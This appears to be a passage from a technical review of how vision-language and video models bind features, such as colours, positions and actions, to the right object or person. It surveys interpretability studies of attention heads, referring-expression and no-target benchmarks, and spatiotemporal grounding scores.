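They applied it to DINOv2-Large, a widely used encoder, on pictures with 18 coloured shapes and 39.9 bits of uncertainty. Many encoders produce a summary token, a single list of numbers for the whole image, alongside the tokens for individual patches. The best probe recovered 19.4 bits (48.5%) from the summary token, while a probe on the full set of patch tokens recovered 36.8 bits (92.2%). The summary token recorded which colours and shapes were present much better than it recorded how they combined.

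Vision-language models generally receive the patch tokens, so for simple shapes most of the binding information should reach the language model. The encoder is therefore less likely to be the source of the errors than these models' behaviour might suggest. But a probe shows only that information can be recovered, and Huang and colleagues point out that a model may never use it.

Features are harder to tie to one object when objects overlap. When the team lowered the camera in a rendered scene so that objects hid more of one another, the share of binding information fell from 58.7% to 45.0%. Both figures exclude what knowledge of the features alone would explain. The team used the summary token together with an average of the patch tokens, so the full set of patch tokens may lose less. The fall is still relevant to video models that average neighbouring tokens to save space.

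### Position indices

If the information reaches the language model, the model must still retrieve the features of one object and not another. Each layer of the model has several attention heads that work in parallel. For every token, a head computes three lists of numbers, called a query, a key and a value. It compares the token's query with the keys of other tokens, then brings in the values of those that match best. Changing a token's query therefore changes which tokens it draws information from, and changing its key changes which queries it matches.

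Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, studied these heads in Qwen2-VL-7B. They gave the model a picture of two coloured shapes and a caption describing one of them, and had it describe the other. As it did, they replaced the output of one head at a time with that head's output for a different picture.

In one version, the other picture showed the same two shapes with their positions swapped. Replacing the output of certain heads, mostly in layers 18 to 21, with their output for that picture pushed the model towards naming the wrong shape. The replacement output carried the target's position in the swapped picture, which was the other shape's position in the original. Assouel and colleagues call these position ID heads because they compute an index of the target's position, regardless of its appearance.

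In another version, the target's place stayed the same but a different shape occupied it. Here, the heads that changed the answer were mostly in layers 21 to 27, and they carried over the new shape's colour. These feature retrieval heads use the position index to fetch the features of the object at that place.

To check this account, the team exchanged the position indices of two shapes without moving anything in the picture. For places A and B, they changed the keys as follows:

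D = average over many pictures of [k(B) − k(A)]

K′(A) = K(A) + D

K′(B) = K(B) − D

Here k(A) is the average key of the patches at place A in one picture, and K(A) stands for those patches' individual keys. If a key is roughly the sum of a part for place and a part for content, averaging over many pictures cancels the content part, leaving D as the difference between the place parts for A and B. Adding D to the keys at A makes those patches match queries for place B. Subtracting D from the keys at B does the reverse.

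The team then asked for the colour of the shape at A. The model gave the colour of the shape at B in 93% to 99% of cases, depending on the pair of places. The exchange worked best in layers 21 to 28, where the feature retrieval heads are. It was far less effective in earlier layers alone or in all layers at once. When it is applied to all layers, the model presumably computes the exchanged index as well as using it, so the two changes cancel. The experiment deliberately caused an attribution error, in which the model recognised a colour in the picture but assigned it to the wrong shape.

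This is one model from 2024, but newer ones seem to work in much the same way. *How VLMs Plan What's Next* (Gandikota, Sen Sharma and colleagues, 2026) studied Qwen3-VL with strips of panels that each contained a shape and a letter. To answer "What is the letter inside the star?", the model first finds the star's panel, mostly using sixteen "binding heads". When the team replaced these heads' outputs with those from a second picture, in 85.9% of cases the model read the letter from the panel position that the requested shape had in the second picture. Replacing the outputs of sixteen random heads had this effect in at most 0.1% of cases. Other heads pass the location to the point where the answer begins, and "gaze heads" use it to read the letter.

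All these kinds of head appear in versions of Qwen3-VL from 2 to 32 billion parameters. The account also partly holds for ordinary photographs. In 83.6% of the lists the model gave of what was in a photograph, its gaze heads attended more to the object it would name next than to the one it had just named.

Lists matter for scenes with several people because a user may ask for each person's actions in turn. After each answer, Qwen3-VL ties the letter it has just written back to a panel and continues from there. When the team cut this link on the strips, the model wrote the same letter again in 67.8% of cases. It was tracking the place rather than the letter, since it usually repeated a letter correctly when the next matching panel contained the same one. A model that works this way would not merge two people merely because both are sitting, but it could describe one of them twice if it lost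 its place.

### Weak indices and wrong answers

Assouel and colleagues connected the position index to errors by comparing pictures of shapes that were as distinct as possible with pictures in which many shapes shared colours and forms. When shapes shared features, the model's internal values represented position less clearly and its descriptions were less accurate. The team then replaced the last token's layer-18 state with an average from pictures of distinct shapes where the target was in the same place.

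| Grid of shapes | Distinct shapes | Shapes sharing features | Sharing features, with the state replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 × 3 | 99% | 89% | 94% |
| 4 × 4 | 79% | 59% | 70% |

The replacement recovered about half of the lost accuracy, so the other half must come from something else. The recovery is good evidence that a blurred index causes some of the errors, since the model could often fetch the right features once it had a clear index. But the replacement also supplied the correct place, so it doesn't show why the index was blurred, and Assouel and colleagues leave that question open.

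In *Linear Mechanisms for Spatiotemporal Reasoning in Vision Language Models*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar link in photographs. They asked models whether one object was to the left or right of another, and studied the models' internal values at the word for each object. Those values contain a component that represents the object's position in the picture. In the median of 11 models, adding the component for the opposite side reversed nearly two-thirds of the answers, while random changes of the same size reversed 29.5%.

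In LLaVA-1.5-7B and Llama 3.2 Vision 11B, wrong answers tended to occur with wrong place components, so the later reasoning about left and right was probably not at fault. LLaVA's wrong answers depended more on other parts of the picture than on the object itself, which suggests that its encoder had failed to find the object. Llama's wrong answers did not show this pattern, so its problem was more likely in connecting the image to the words. Because the same wrong answer can have different causes in different models, a remedy that helps one may not help another.

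### Pointing at objects one at a time

People avoid interference by attending to one object at a time. Molmo-7B, an open model, is trained to do something similar in text. When asked to count boats, for example, it writes each boat's coordinates before giving the total. It was unclear whether the coordinates reflect how the model processes the picture or are just a format for its answers.

Haputhanthri and colleagues found that Molmo's attention moves from object to object as it writes coordinates. Attention matched the coordinates most closely in layer 19. When they replaced the attention for one point with the attention for another, the model tended to write the other point's coordinates. A small set of attention heads in that layer, which they call search heads, produced most of this effect. Qwen2.5-VL has similar heads, and disabling even a few of them substantially reduced its accuracy.

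They then trained two versions of Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same tasks, one to answer directly and the other to point first, by writing each object's coordinates, colour and shape before answering. In the search task, training pictures had at most one target. Both versions were nearly perfect on new pictures with one target, but only the pointing version stayed accurate when there were more, although extra targets should make the task easier. In the counting task, training pictures had up to ten objects and test pictures had 11 to 15. The direct version's accuracy fell to 0% on the larger counts, while the pointing version still did well.

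Versions that wrote dots in place of coordinates did worse, so longer answers alone don't explain the gain. Versions that described each object before locating it also did worse. Writing the location immediately before the description worked best, as one would expect if the coordinates direct the model's attention to a place and the model then describes what is there. After the training, much less of the model's attention went to distractors.

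Haputhanthri and colleagues conclude that pointing eliminates binding errors, but their results don't support so strong a claim. The search pictures they describe for testing larger numbers of targets all contain the target. The test can therefore detect when a model misses a blue H, but not when it makes an illusory conjunction by reporting a blue H in a picture that has only a blue F and a red H. On real photographs, the pointing version again handled larger counts better, but both versions struggled even with numbers they had been trained on. The training also required program-generated examples for each task, and the team doubts that this would work for a broad range of tasks.

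### From shapes to people

Almost all the evidence on how models bind features comes from still pictures, mostly of simple objects that don't touch. People differ from these objects in ways that probably make binding harder.

Unlike the colour of a square, an action is not confined to the patches of the person performing it. When a man picks up a phone, the action involves his hand, the phone and the table over several frames, and the phone may be closer to a woman nearby than to him. When people pass in front of one another, they occupy almost the same place in the picture, so a position index has little information to distinguish them. Depth may not help much either, because Kang and colleagues found that LLaVA-1.5-7B represents it in nearly the same way as height. People also resemble one another more than a square resembles a circle, and Assouel and colleagues found that indices were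 weakest when objects were similar.

The tie may also fail when people move. Suppose the man, sitting on the left of the table, picks up the phone and then changes seats with the woman. An index that means "left" now leads to her. If the model finds the man in his new seat and then retrieves what happened in that seat earlier, it will assign him the woman's action. This is an inference from experiments on still pictures, and none of the studies described here tested it.

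The inference is open to doubt because Qwen3-VL encodes the time of each visual token as well as its position in the frame, so its index could mean "left, at three seconds". The model would then still have to connect the man's place at three seconds with his place at eight, using his appearance or the frames in between. Assouel and colleagues compare their position indices with the visual indices that the psychologist Zenon Pylyshyn proposed for human vision, which stay with an object as it moves. The position indices found in these models so far represent places, and nobody has shown that they can follow a moving object.

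Few studies have yet looked directly inside video models. Kang and colleagues come closest. In LLaVA-Video, VideoLLaMA3 and Qwen2.5, they found a component at the word for an object that records when the object appears, much like the one that records its place. Changing this component in LLaVA-Video shifted the model's answers between "before" and "after". However, they asked about when things appeared, not which of two people did something.

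*Map the Flow* (2025) traces how information moves between frames by blocking attention between chosen tokens, such as those of earlier and later frames, and measuring how the probability of the answer changes. According to a summary of the results in *SPOD* (2026), information moves between frames in the early and middle layers, before the model relates the video to the words of the question. If a model does connect the man's positions in successive frames, it plausibly does so in those layers.

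*CircuitProbe* (2025) used a similar method on the LLaVA-NeXT models and found that information about an object stays concentrated in the visual tokens at its location. This fits a location-based account, but the experiments did not include people swapping places. *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose* (2026) notes that researchers have rarely extended this kind of analysis to video. It studies a 12-layer network that classifies clips rather than answering questions.

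To test this directly, researchers could combine the existing methods by filming two people who change seats after one picks up a phone, then swapping the position indices in only the earlier or only the later frames. If the model binds actions to places, swapping the indices should move the action from one person to the other, as it moved colours between shapes. The test needs access to a model's internal values, so outside researchers could run it on open models but not on the leading closed ones.

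Even a clear result would explain only some of the errors. In Faure and colleagues' actor test, coloured boxes let a model identify each person wherever they go, yet most models still chose the other person's action more often than chance.

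## Telling a model which person is meant

The most explicit way to show a model which person is meant is to draw a box around them in every frame. Most people who ask a model about a video have not done this, so they have to identify the person another way.

The usual alternative is a referring expression, which identifies the person by position ("the second person from the left"), appearance ("the woman in the green coat") or action ("the one who turned back"). Software can also pass the model the coordinates of a box around the person, and some systems accept a reference photograph.

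Different ways of indicating a person leave the model different amounts of work. A tracked box marks where the person is in every frame. Coordinates mark a place in one frame, so the model has to find that place and follow whoever is there. If the person is described by position, the model has to find everyone and count. If the person is described by an action, it has to work out who did what before it can start on the question.

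### Boxes, coordinates and phrases on the same questions

Faure and colleagues measured how much the way of identifying a person matters by giving five models the 2,000 questions of their actor test in three versions. The first had the usual tracked boxes. The second had plain video, and the question gave the coordinates of the person's box at the clip's midpoint. The third had plain video and a phrase such as "leftmost person", which a program derived from people's positions at the midpoint.

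| Model | Tracked boxes | Coordinates | Phrase about position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 67.70% | 57.05% | 62.60% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 65.95% | 51.35% | 59.45% |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.45% | 49.75% | 59.80% |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 58.65% | 39.45% | 52.70% |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 47.90% | 38.10% | 46.75% |

The models scored between 9.8 and 19.2 points lower when coordinates replaced boxes. Phrases recovered 5.55 to 13.25 of those points, but every model still scored 1.15 to 6.5 points higher with boxes.

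InternVL3.5-8B lost the most, answering 1,173 questions correctly with boxes and 789 with coordinates, a loss of 384. The clips and answer options were the same, so the loss did not come from worse action recognition. With phrases, the model answered 1,054 correctly, 265 more than with coordinates. More than two-thirds of the loss therefore came from the coordinates themselves rather than from having to find a person without a box.

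The coordinate scores depend on more than grounding, the ability to connect a description to a place in the picture. The model also has to know the numbering convention, which ran from 0 to 1000 for the Qwen and InternVL models and from 0 to 1 for Gemma. The question also did not say which frame the coordinates referred to, and if the person walks across the room, the same coordinates can mark an empty chair in one frame and somebody else in another. Still, coordinates given this way are a poor means of identifying a person. With them, InternVL3.5-38B scored only about six points more than it had with no video at all.

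The remaining gap between phrases and boxes is also hard to interpret. Faure and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of working out who is meant, but some of it may arise because people change places. The phrases, too, describe positions at the clip's midpoint, so if people change places, "second person from the left" refers to someone else for part of the clip. Repeating the comparison on clips in which nobody changes places would show how much of the gap this explains.

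No format was best for every model when a question referred to two people. On the interaction questions, Qwen3.5-27B did best with coordinates (79.6%), followed by boxes (77.3%) and phrases (73.0%), so at least this model can use coordinates. The other four models did best with boxes. Phrases fell much further behind boxes in scenes with four people than in scenes with two, and counting is a likely reason. When there are only two people, identifying the one on the left also identifies the other, but with four the model has to count twice, and a mistake in either count is enough to make the answer wrong.

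When the red and blue boxes were swapped, only Gemma-4-E4B showed a difference in accuracy too large to attribute to chance. It scored 50.0% when the target's box was red and 47.9% when it was blue.

### Phrases that pick out an object in a photograph

Most tests of referring expressions isolate the step of picking someone out, because the model has to find the target but not say what the person is doing. In RefCOCO, the standard test for photographs, the model takes a picture and a phrase and outputs one bounding box. The box counts as correct if its overlap score with the right box is at least 0.5.

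Models have little room left to improve on this test. *Ref-Adv* (Dong, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen2.5-VL-72B, from 2025, gets 92.7% right. *Interpretable Zero-shot Referring Expression Comprehension with Query-driven Scene Graphs* (2026) points out that the labelled box does not always fit the phrase, so some of the remaining errors come from the labels rather than the models.

But the phrases average fewer than four words, and the target is often easy to guess. When Dong and colleagues replaced every phrase with "the one", Qwen2.5-VL-72B still chose the right object 35.1% of the time. When they scrambled the word order instead, it scored 82.8%. A model that ignores word order can't tell "the man behind the woman" from "the woman behind the man", but it can still score well on this test, so a high score is little evidence that a model understands such phrases.

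Their own test uses photographs with several objects of the same kind, at least one of which fits only part of the description. The team kept a description only if three checkers all agreed that it was correct and unambiguous. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 58.3%. On a smaller public subset, it got 57.0% right when the picture had two or three other objects of the same kind and 41.1% when it had seven or more. This test is a better guide than RefCOCO to how well a model will find one person in a group, although it covers objects of all kinds.

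Models can also use visual markers to give their answers. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, both from 2024, were poor at writing coordinates, so Dong and colleagues used software to number the candidate objects in the picture and let these models answer with a number.

### Appearance and motion in video

The equivalent task in video is to return a mask, the exact set of pixels that belong to the target, for every frame. Ref-YouTube-VOS, for years the largest test of this kind, has 3,978 videos and 15,009 phrases. Its score, J&F, is the average of J, the overlap score computed on masks instead of boxes, and F, the accuracy of the outline. In a comparison in *MeViS* (Ding, Liu and colleagues, December 2025), the best result was 67.8, by the paper's own system, LMPM++.

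Many of these phrases describe appearance, and one frame is enough to resolve them. To find "the woman in the green coat", a system can outline her in any frame where she is visible and follow her through the rest. One frame is not enough to resolve "the one who turned back", because it shows several people walking but not whether any of them has changed direction. The system has to follow every candidate and compare each one's earlier and later directions to identify who turned before it can outline that person. If it attributes the turn to the wrong person, everything it then reports about "the one who turned back" will also be about the wrong person.

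The phrases in MeViS identify objects mainly by their motion. Ding and colleagues chose 2,006 videos with several moving objects, many of them similar in appearance. In a video of three parrots, for example, one is described as "the bird flying away". Annotators had to leave out colour and shape if the motion alone identified the target. Checkers then discarded any phrase whose target they could easily find from a single frame.

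An experiment with VLT, a method that processes one frame at a time, shows that the selection worked. VLT scored 63.1 on Ref-YouTube-VOS, slightly higher than a method designed for video, but only 27.8 on MeViS. When Ding and colleagues modified VLT to combine information from all the frames, its MeViS score rose to 35.5, while its Ref-YouTube-VOS score fell to 62.7.

LMPM++ scored 43.9 on MeViSv2, an extended version with 33,072 phrases. Competition entries from 2026 score far higher. *The 1st Winner for 5th PVUW MeViS-Text Challenge* (He, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports 79.0 from the spring, and *Multi-Agent Target-Existence Verification and Learned Mask Geometry Refinement* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports 79.2 from August. Each competition used its own hidden test set, so it is unclear exactly how much of the rise is progress, but easier clips are unlikely to explain a 35-point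 difference.

The system by He and colleagues deals with the action first. Gemini 3.1 Pro works out which individuals fit the whole event, picks the frame where each is clearest and describes how the target looks there. For "Bull being pushed back in a round", it described a brown bull with white markings on its side, on the right of the frame, facing left with its horns locked. This turns a phrase about motion into one about appearance. Another model, SAM 3, then outlines the target and follows it through the video. If Gemini chooses the wrong bull, the rest of the process will precisely outline the wrong animal, unless a later check of the target's behaviour catches the mistake.

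Lee and colleagues first use SAM 3 to outline and track every object of the right kind, and their system numbers the objects. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each choose the numbered object that fits the phrase, and a further call to GPT-5.6 Sol settles disagreements. The last 1.35 points of the team's score came from adjusting the outlines to match the annotators' style, without changing which objects were chosen. J&F therefore depends on the quality of the outlines as well as the choice of object, and a difference of a point or two between systems may have nothing to do with finding the right individual.

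*VISTA* (Aparcedo, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) tested models on the same videos with full sentences, such as "A man in a suit walks into the room and sits down", and with shortened versions, such as "A man in a suit". Models had to box the target in each frame and were scored on the average overlap with the correct box. CogVLM scored 60.6 with the short phrases and 50.1 with the full sentences, but Qwen3-VL did slightly better with the full sentences (64.4 against 62.9). The comparison does not isolate the effect of describing motion, because the full sentence still mentions the suit and a model can ignore the rest, and because the short phrase may fit two men.

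In their breakdown by who is involved, CogVLM scored 70.2 on interactions between a person and an animal but 44.7 on those between two people. Qwen3-VL scored 74.5 and 66.2 on the same two categories. The word "man" is enough to identify the target when a man is walking a dog, but the model needs the rest of the description when he is talking to another man.

### Tracking everything that fits a phrase

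A phrase can also apply to several individuals at once. In referring multi-object tracking, a system takes a video and a phrase such as "moving cars" and outputs a track for every object that fits. The usual test, Refer-KITTI, has 18 videos filmed from a car. Its score, HOTA, combines how well a system finds the right objects with how well it keeps each one's identity over time.

Two recent systems have nearly equal scores. Hu, Sun and colleagues (2026) report a HOTA of 54.00 in *YesTrack*. Pai, Wang and colleagues (2026) added a module to an existing system, FlexHook, and report 53.98 in *Referring Multi-Object Tracking in Moving-Camera Videos via Global Motion Compensation*. On Refer-KITTI-V2, which has a far larger vocabulary, the systems score 43.75 and 42.6, respectively.

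YesTrack separates following from choosing. An ordinary tracker first produces tracks for everything in view. The system then cuts each object out of the frame and gives the cut-out to a small Qwen3-VL model with the phrase and the object's position, asking for a yes or no. It doesn't wait for a written answer, but computes a probability from the model's internal scores for the two words:

p = exp(score of "yes") / (exp(score of "yes") + exp(score of "no"))

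It keeps objects with a p of at least 0.8 and drops those at 0.2 or below. For the rest, it repeats the query with cut-outs from several frames. Cutting an object out removes most of its neighbours from view, which should reduce interference between them, but it also removes context that a phrase like "the man next to the van" depends on.

The system makes errors both in tracking objects and in choosing which ones match the phrase. When Hu and colleagues gave it perfect tracks, its HOTA score rose to 72.80, so tracking accounts for much of the shortfall. Even with perfect tracks, about a quarter of the objects it accepted did not fit the phrase.

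Phrases about motion are again a weak point, but this has little effect on the total score because only 21 of Refer-KITTI's 150 test phrases concern whether something is moving. Pai and colleagues found that iKUN, an older system, scored 27.7 on those and 45.9 on the rest. One cause is that the camera itself moves, so a parked car moves across the picture as the camera passes it, while a car driving just ahead hardly shifts.

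Their module estimates the camera's movement from points on the road and predicts how far each object would shift in the picture if it were standing still. It subtracts this predicted shift from the actual one to get the object's own movement. This raised iKUN's score on phrases about moving objects to 37.1, but the system that already did best on those phrases gained only 0.4 points. Handheld and body-worn cameras presumably cause the same confusion over "the man who walked away", and their footage often lacks the flat road surface this correction needs.

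### When nobody fits the description

If the man picked up the phone and a user asks a model to outline "the woman who picked up the phone", the model should return nothing. A model that outlines the woman has accepted the request's false attribution, much as the models in *VELOCITI* accepted false captions.

Ordinary training encourages this mistake. Yang, Ling and colleagues explain in *Teaching MLLMs to Say No* (2026) that models usually learn to locate objects from examples in which the target is always present. A carelessly drawn box sometimes overlaps the target by luck, while "none" is always wrong, so the model learns to draw a box every time.

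In their experiments on photographs, simply adding phrases without a target caused the opposite problem. The models began to refuse when the target was there, because "none" is easier to learn than an exact box. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's better attempts, stalled for another reason. The model never tried "none" for these phrases, so none of its attempts earned a reward it could learn from. The team therefore forces a "none" into each such set of attempts and rewards it. When the target exists, a good box earns 1, a bad box 0 and a refusal −1. They report that this balances refusing and locating better than standard training.

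The video dataset MeViSv2 includes 3,503 phrases that match nothing in their videos. Annotators could make them by altering true phrases, but each had to describe motion and relate to its video. Ding and colleagues measure no-target accuracy, the share of these phrases for which a system returns nothing, and target accuracy, the share of ordinary phrases for which it returns something. Five of the eight methods they tested always outline something, so they scored 0% on no-target accuracy and 100% on target accuracy. LMPM++ did best, with 45.7% and 87.4%.

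The competition systems of 2026 are much better at recognizing when a phrase has no target. In the August competition, Lee and colleagues' system correctly returned nothing for 34 of the 36 such phrases. The results in *Key-Frame Reasoning with SAM3* (2026) imply that the runner-up did so for 35 and the third-place system for 30. These systems check each phrase in several stages, so asking one model a single question may well do worse.

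The first version of Lee and colleagues' system rejected all 38 phrases with no matching target in validation, but only 29 of 36 in the competition. It chose the best candidate and judged whether the target existed in the same step, and the team concluded that a plausible candidate biased the judgement towards acceptance. In examples from the training data, it accepted an elephant that walked in the opposite direction to the one described, and a dog that ran but never slipped and fell as the phrase required. In another example, the phrase named the wrong animal as the one acting. It described an adult monkey lifting a small one, but the small one had climbed onto the adult.

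The improved version includes a separate check for whether anything anywhere in the video matches the complete phrase. The three models first answer without being told which candidate the system chose. They check the kind of object, the action, its direction, the order of events and who did what to whom. They may reject the phrase only if something in the video contradicts it. This change alone raised correct rejections from 29 to 34.

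Target accuracy also rose slightly, to 98.8%, but this metric counts any non-empty answer to an ordinary phrase as correct, even if the system outlines the man when the phrase describes the woman. Only J&F penalises that mistake, and it does not distinguish outlining the wrong person from outlining the right person badly.

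## Locating an action in space and time

A sentence about a video often describes only part of it. In spatiotemporal grounding, a system receives an untrimmed video and a sentence such as "the man in the grey shirt picks up the phone and walks behind the woman", and must return a start time, an end time and a tube around the man. Segmentation tests such as MeViS require only the outline of the target. A tube also shows which person the system selected, which a written answer may leave unclear.

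Most teams test on two datasets. One, VidSTG, covers people, animals and objects. It has 99,943 video-sentence pairs, in which 44,808 of the sentences are statements and 55,135 are questions. Kołodziejczyk, Presta and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Query-Insensitive Behavior in Spatio-Temporal Video Grounding*, count 6,924 videos in it, with clips lasting from three seconds to three minutes.

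HC-STVG shows people, often several in a scene, and its sentences describe a person's appearance, actions and interactions. The first version has 5,660 clips and the second has 16,544. In the second version, every clip lasts 20 seconds and comes with one sentence, and the action usually takes up 20% to 40% of the clip. Its test labels are not public, so teams report results on 2,000 validation clips.

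### How the scores work

Researchers score the times and the tube separately:

temporal overlap = shared frames / all frames in either span

tube overlap = sum of the box overlap scores over the shared frames / all frames in either span

Shared frames are those in both the predicted and the true time spans. Papers usually report the average of each score over all test sentences, multiplied by 100, and the share of answers whose tube overlap exceeds 0.3 or 0.5.

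Suppose the man's action lasts 100 frames and a system finds exactly those frames. Its box follows him for 60 frames with an overlap score of 0.8, then covers the woman for the other 40 with an overlap of 0. The temporal overlap is 100/100 = 1.0. The tube overlap is (60 × 0.8 + 40 × 0)/100 = 0.48, so the answer passes the 0.3 threshold with 40% of its frames on the wrong person. It would still pass if the box covered her for 62 frames, since 38 × 0.8/100 = 0.304.

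Answers that never leave the man can get the same tube score:

| Answer | Frames on the wrong person | Temporal overlap | Tube overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact times, good boxes for 60 frames, then the neighbour | 40 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| Only the first 60 frames, good boxes on the right person | 0 | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| Exact times, right person throughout, loose boxes (overlap 0.48) | 0 | 1.0 | 0.48 |

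The first and third answers score the same on both measures, but the first is much worse for anyone who wants to know what the man did.

### A detector-style method

*ScanFocus* (Chen, Dai and colleagues, 2026) adapts the design of object detectors to this task. The system takes 64 frames spread evenly over the clip. One pretrained network encodes each frame together with the words of the sentence, a second encodes motion, and another module combines their outputs. Two decoders then work in parallel. One produces a box for each frame, and the other estimates how likely the action is to start or end at that frame.

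In a 20-second clip, 64 frames are about a third of a second apart, so the start of a quick action can fall between two of them. The system makes a second pass with eight frames around the estimated start and eight around the estimated end, at twice the original rate. It uses the boxes from the first pass to pick out the person's appearance, gives more weight to motion associated with that appearance, and estimates both times again. In a test at reduced resolution, the second pass raised average temporal overlap on the first version of HC-STVG from 50.9 to 53.7.

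The second pass keeps the person boxed in the first pass. If the first pass boxed the woman, the second searches her movements for the start and end of the action.

### A language-model method

In *STVG-R1*, Zhang, Gao and colleagues (2026) have the model answer with a number instead of coordinates, as Dong and colleagues did for photographs. A detector finds the people and objects in the first frame, and tracking software follows them. The detector runs again every 15 frames to catch anyone who has appeared since. The software draws a small red number on each person or object and keeps that number the same throughout the clip. Qwen2.5-VL-7B receives two of these frames per second with the sentence, reasons in text, and answers with one number, a start and an end. The system then looks up the boxes that belong to that number.

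To train the model, Zhang and colleagues have it write eight answers to each question and reward each one:

reward = temporal overlap + 1 if the number is right and appears in the predicted span + 1 if the format is right

Training makes answers more likely if they score above their group's average. An answer that chooses the neighbour loses a full point, however well its times fit. Replacing that point with the average box overlap slightly lowered the tube score on the first version of HC-STVG, from 39.1 to 38.6.

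The numbers and the training help with different parts of the task. Without either, Qwen2.5-VL-7B had a temporal score of 40.3 and a tube score of 19.7. Adding numbers without training raised the tube score to 24.8 but slightly lowered the temporal score. Training on times alone, without numbers, raised the temporal score to 57.5 but the tube score only to 24.7. With both, the temporal score was 56.9 and the tube score was 39.1.

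Two other systems do better on tubes. In *Detector-Empowered Video Large Language Model for Efficient Spatio-Temporal Grounding*, Gao, Xue and colleagues (2025) present DEViL, whose language model finds the time span and produces a special token. A detector then uses the token's internal values to determine whom to box. In *Locate Anything in Videos*, Rasheed, Siddiqui and colleagues (2026) train a small Qwen3-VL to write the time span first and then all the boxes at once, which they call Parallel Tube Decoding.

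In a version of the system that writes the boxes one after another, correcting one misplaced box improved the boxes that followed, so an early mistake spreads along the tube. Writing the boxes in parallel prevents this, but then no box can draw on the one before it, and the system has to recognise the person afresh for each box.

### Current scores

The table gives average scores on both versions of HC-STVG. The figures for Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o come from Rasheed and colleagues. Both are older general models that, unlike the other four, were not trained specifically for this task.

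| System | Temporal, v1 | Tube, v1 | Temporal, v2 | Tube, v2 | Tubes above 0.3, v2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parallel Tube Decoding (2026) | 59.4 | 45.6 | 63.1 | 43.6 | 71.0% |
| DEViL (2025) | 59.0 | 43.1 | 61.7 | 42.5 | 67.3% |
| ScanFocus (2026) | 55.5 | 41.8 | 62.4 | 41.7 | 68.4% |
| STVG-R1 (2026) | 56.9 | 39.1 | 61.3 | 40.8 | 67.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.1 | 25.9 | 60.4 | 24.5 | 34.6% |
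| GPT-4o | 27.5 | 7.9 | 32.7 | 9.1 | 5.7% |

The specialised detector and the trained language models have similar scores. Gemini 2.5 Pro located the action in time almost as well as they did, but its tube scores are far lower. It may have boxed the wrong people or drawn inaccurate boxes around the right ones.

Scores for untrained models also depend heavily on how a team runs the test. On the second version, Gao and colleagues report a tube score of 21.9 for Qwen3-VL-8B, Zhang and colleagues report 17.2, and *Learning Compositional Spatio-Temporal Video Grounding with Synthetic Curriculum* (2026) reports 11.2. Zhang and colleagues raised their score to 35.8 without further training by drawing numbers on the frames. Part of that gain has little to do with choosing between people, because their test without numbers asked the model to find the person in still frames, and the model often found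 nobody when the sentence described a movement.

### The right person or the most prominent one

Two calculations suggest that trained systems usually box the right person on HC-STVG. In the first, Chen and colleagues gave their system the true start and end times. On the first version of the dataset, the share of tubes with an overlap score above 0.3 rose from 67.5% to 94.0%, and the share above 0.5 rose from 42.2% to 86.9%. A tube that follows the wrong person throughout would score close to zero unless the two people overlap in the picture, so no more than about 6% of the answers can have this error. Chen and colleagues conclude that timing is the main obstacle. Their result does not rule out tubes that switch to another person partway.

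The second is a rough estimate from the figures for STVG-R1. Dividing the tube score by the temporal score gives the average box overlap on the shared frames, weighted toward answers whose times fit well. For the first version this is 39.1/56.9, or about 0.69. Zhang and colleagues report that perfect times and number choices would give a tube score of only 67.7, because the tracked boxes don't match the human-drawn ones exactly. The model's overlap is already at that level where its times are right, so it can't be choosing the wrong number very often.

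But finding the right person may not require much understanding of the sentence. Kołodziejczyk and colleagues trained TA-STVG, an earlier detector-style system, on the second version of HC-STVG with every sentence left blank. Its tube score was 26.2, almost three-quarters of the 35.7 it reached when trained with the sentences. A fixed box in the middle of the picture for the middle of the clip scored only 6.3, so the system must have been using the video.

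They also gave trained systems sentences from unrelated videos. The boxes usually landed on the main people or objects in the scene. TA-STVG's tube score, still measured against the original person, fell from 33.5 to 20.6 on HC-STVG and from 34.2 to 9.7 on VidSTG's statements. These experiments cover two detector-style systems and no language models. Some of the unrelated sentences, such as one about a man turning around, may also happen to fit the new video.

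This makes the first two calculations less reassuring. If the sentence usually describes the most prominent person, a system can often pick the right person without using the sentence. The errors would show up when it is asked about someone in the background, which matters in surveillance footage, where the person of interest may not be in the middle of the picture. HC-STVG could test for this if each clip had a second sentence about another person, because a system that returned the same tube for both sentences would be wrong at least once.

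Similar targets seem harder to tell apart even when a model doesn't have to locate the action in time. Aparcedo and colleagues tested models on clips that contain only the relevant part of the video. Grounding DINO, a detector without a large language model, scored 52.1 on interactions between a person and an animal, 29.9 on those between two people and 12.6 on those between two animals. CogVLM and Qwen3-VL showed the same kind of gap. Differences in scenes and target sizes may explain some of it.

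### A score for the wrong person

A wrong-person score would be based on which person in the scene each box within the true time span fits best. It could include the share of those boxes that fit the wrong person best and the share of answers in which most of those boxes do. For the three answers in the worked example, the first share would be 40%, 0% and 0%, although their tube scores are the same.

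HC-STVG and VidSTG pair each sentence with the boxes of only one target. Measuring whether a model confuses the target with a neighbour also requires the neighbours' boxes, which a detector and a tracker could mostly supply. STVG-R1 already has these boxes, so Zhang and colleagues could count how often the model gives another person's number, but their main results report only overlap.

Newer datasets make the task harder without adding this measure. *Towards Generalized Spatio-Temporal Grounding in Long Videos* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) uses videos of five to ten minutes, in which the median action takes up about 2% of the running time. A sentence may match several targets or none. The hardest sentences without a match are true sentences with only one important condition changed. The test counts any tube returned for such a sentence as an error.

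However, when several targets match, systems don't have to track which box belongs to which target across frames, so swapping two boxes doesn't lower their score. Wang and colleagues' own system has a tube score of 30.3 on the sentences that have a match.

### Matching the action and the person separately

A sentence such as "the woman in the green coat picks up the phone" contains clues about appearance and action. *Unleashing the Potential of Multimodal LLMs for Zero-Shot Spatio-Temporal Video Grounding* (2025) reports that language models often fail to use all these clues together. A model that relies on appearance may select the whole time the woman is in view, while one that relies on the action may select a moment when somebody else picks something up.

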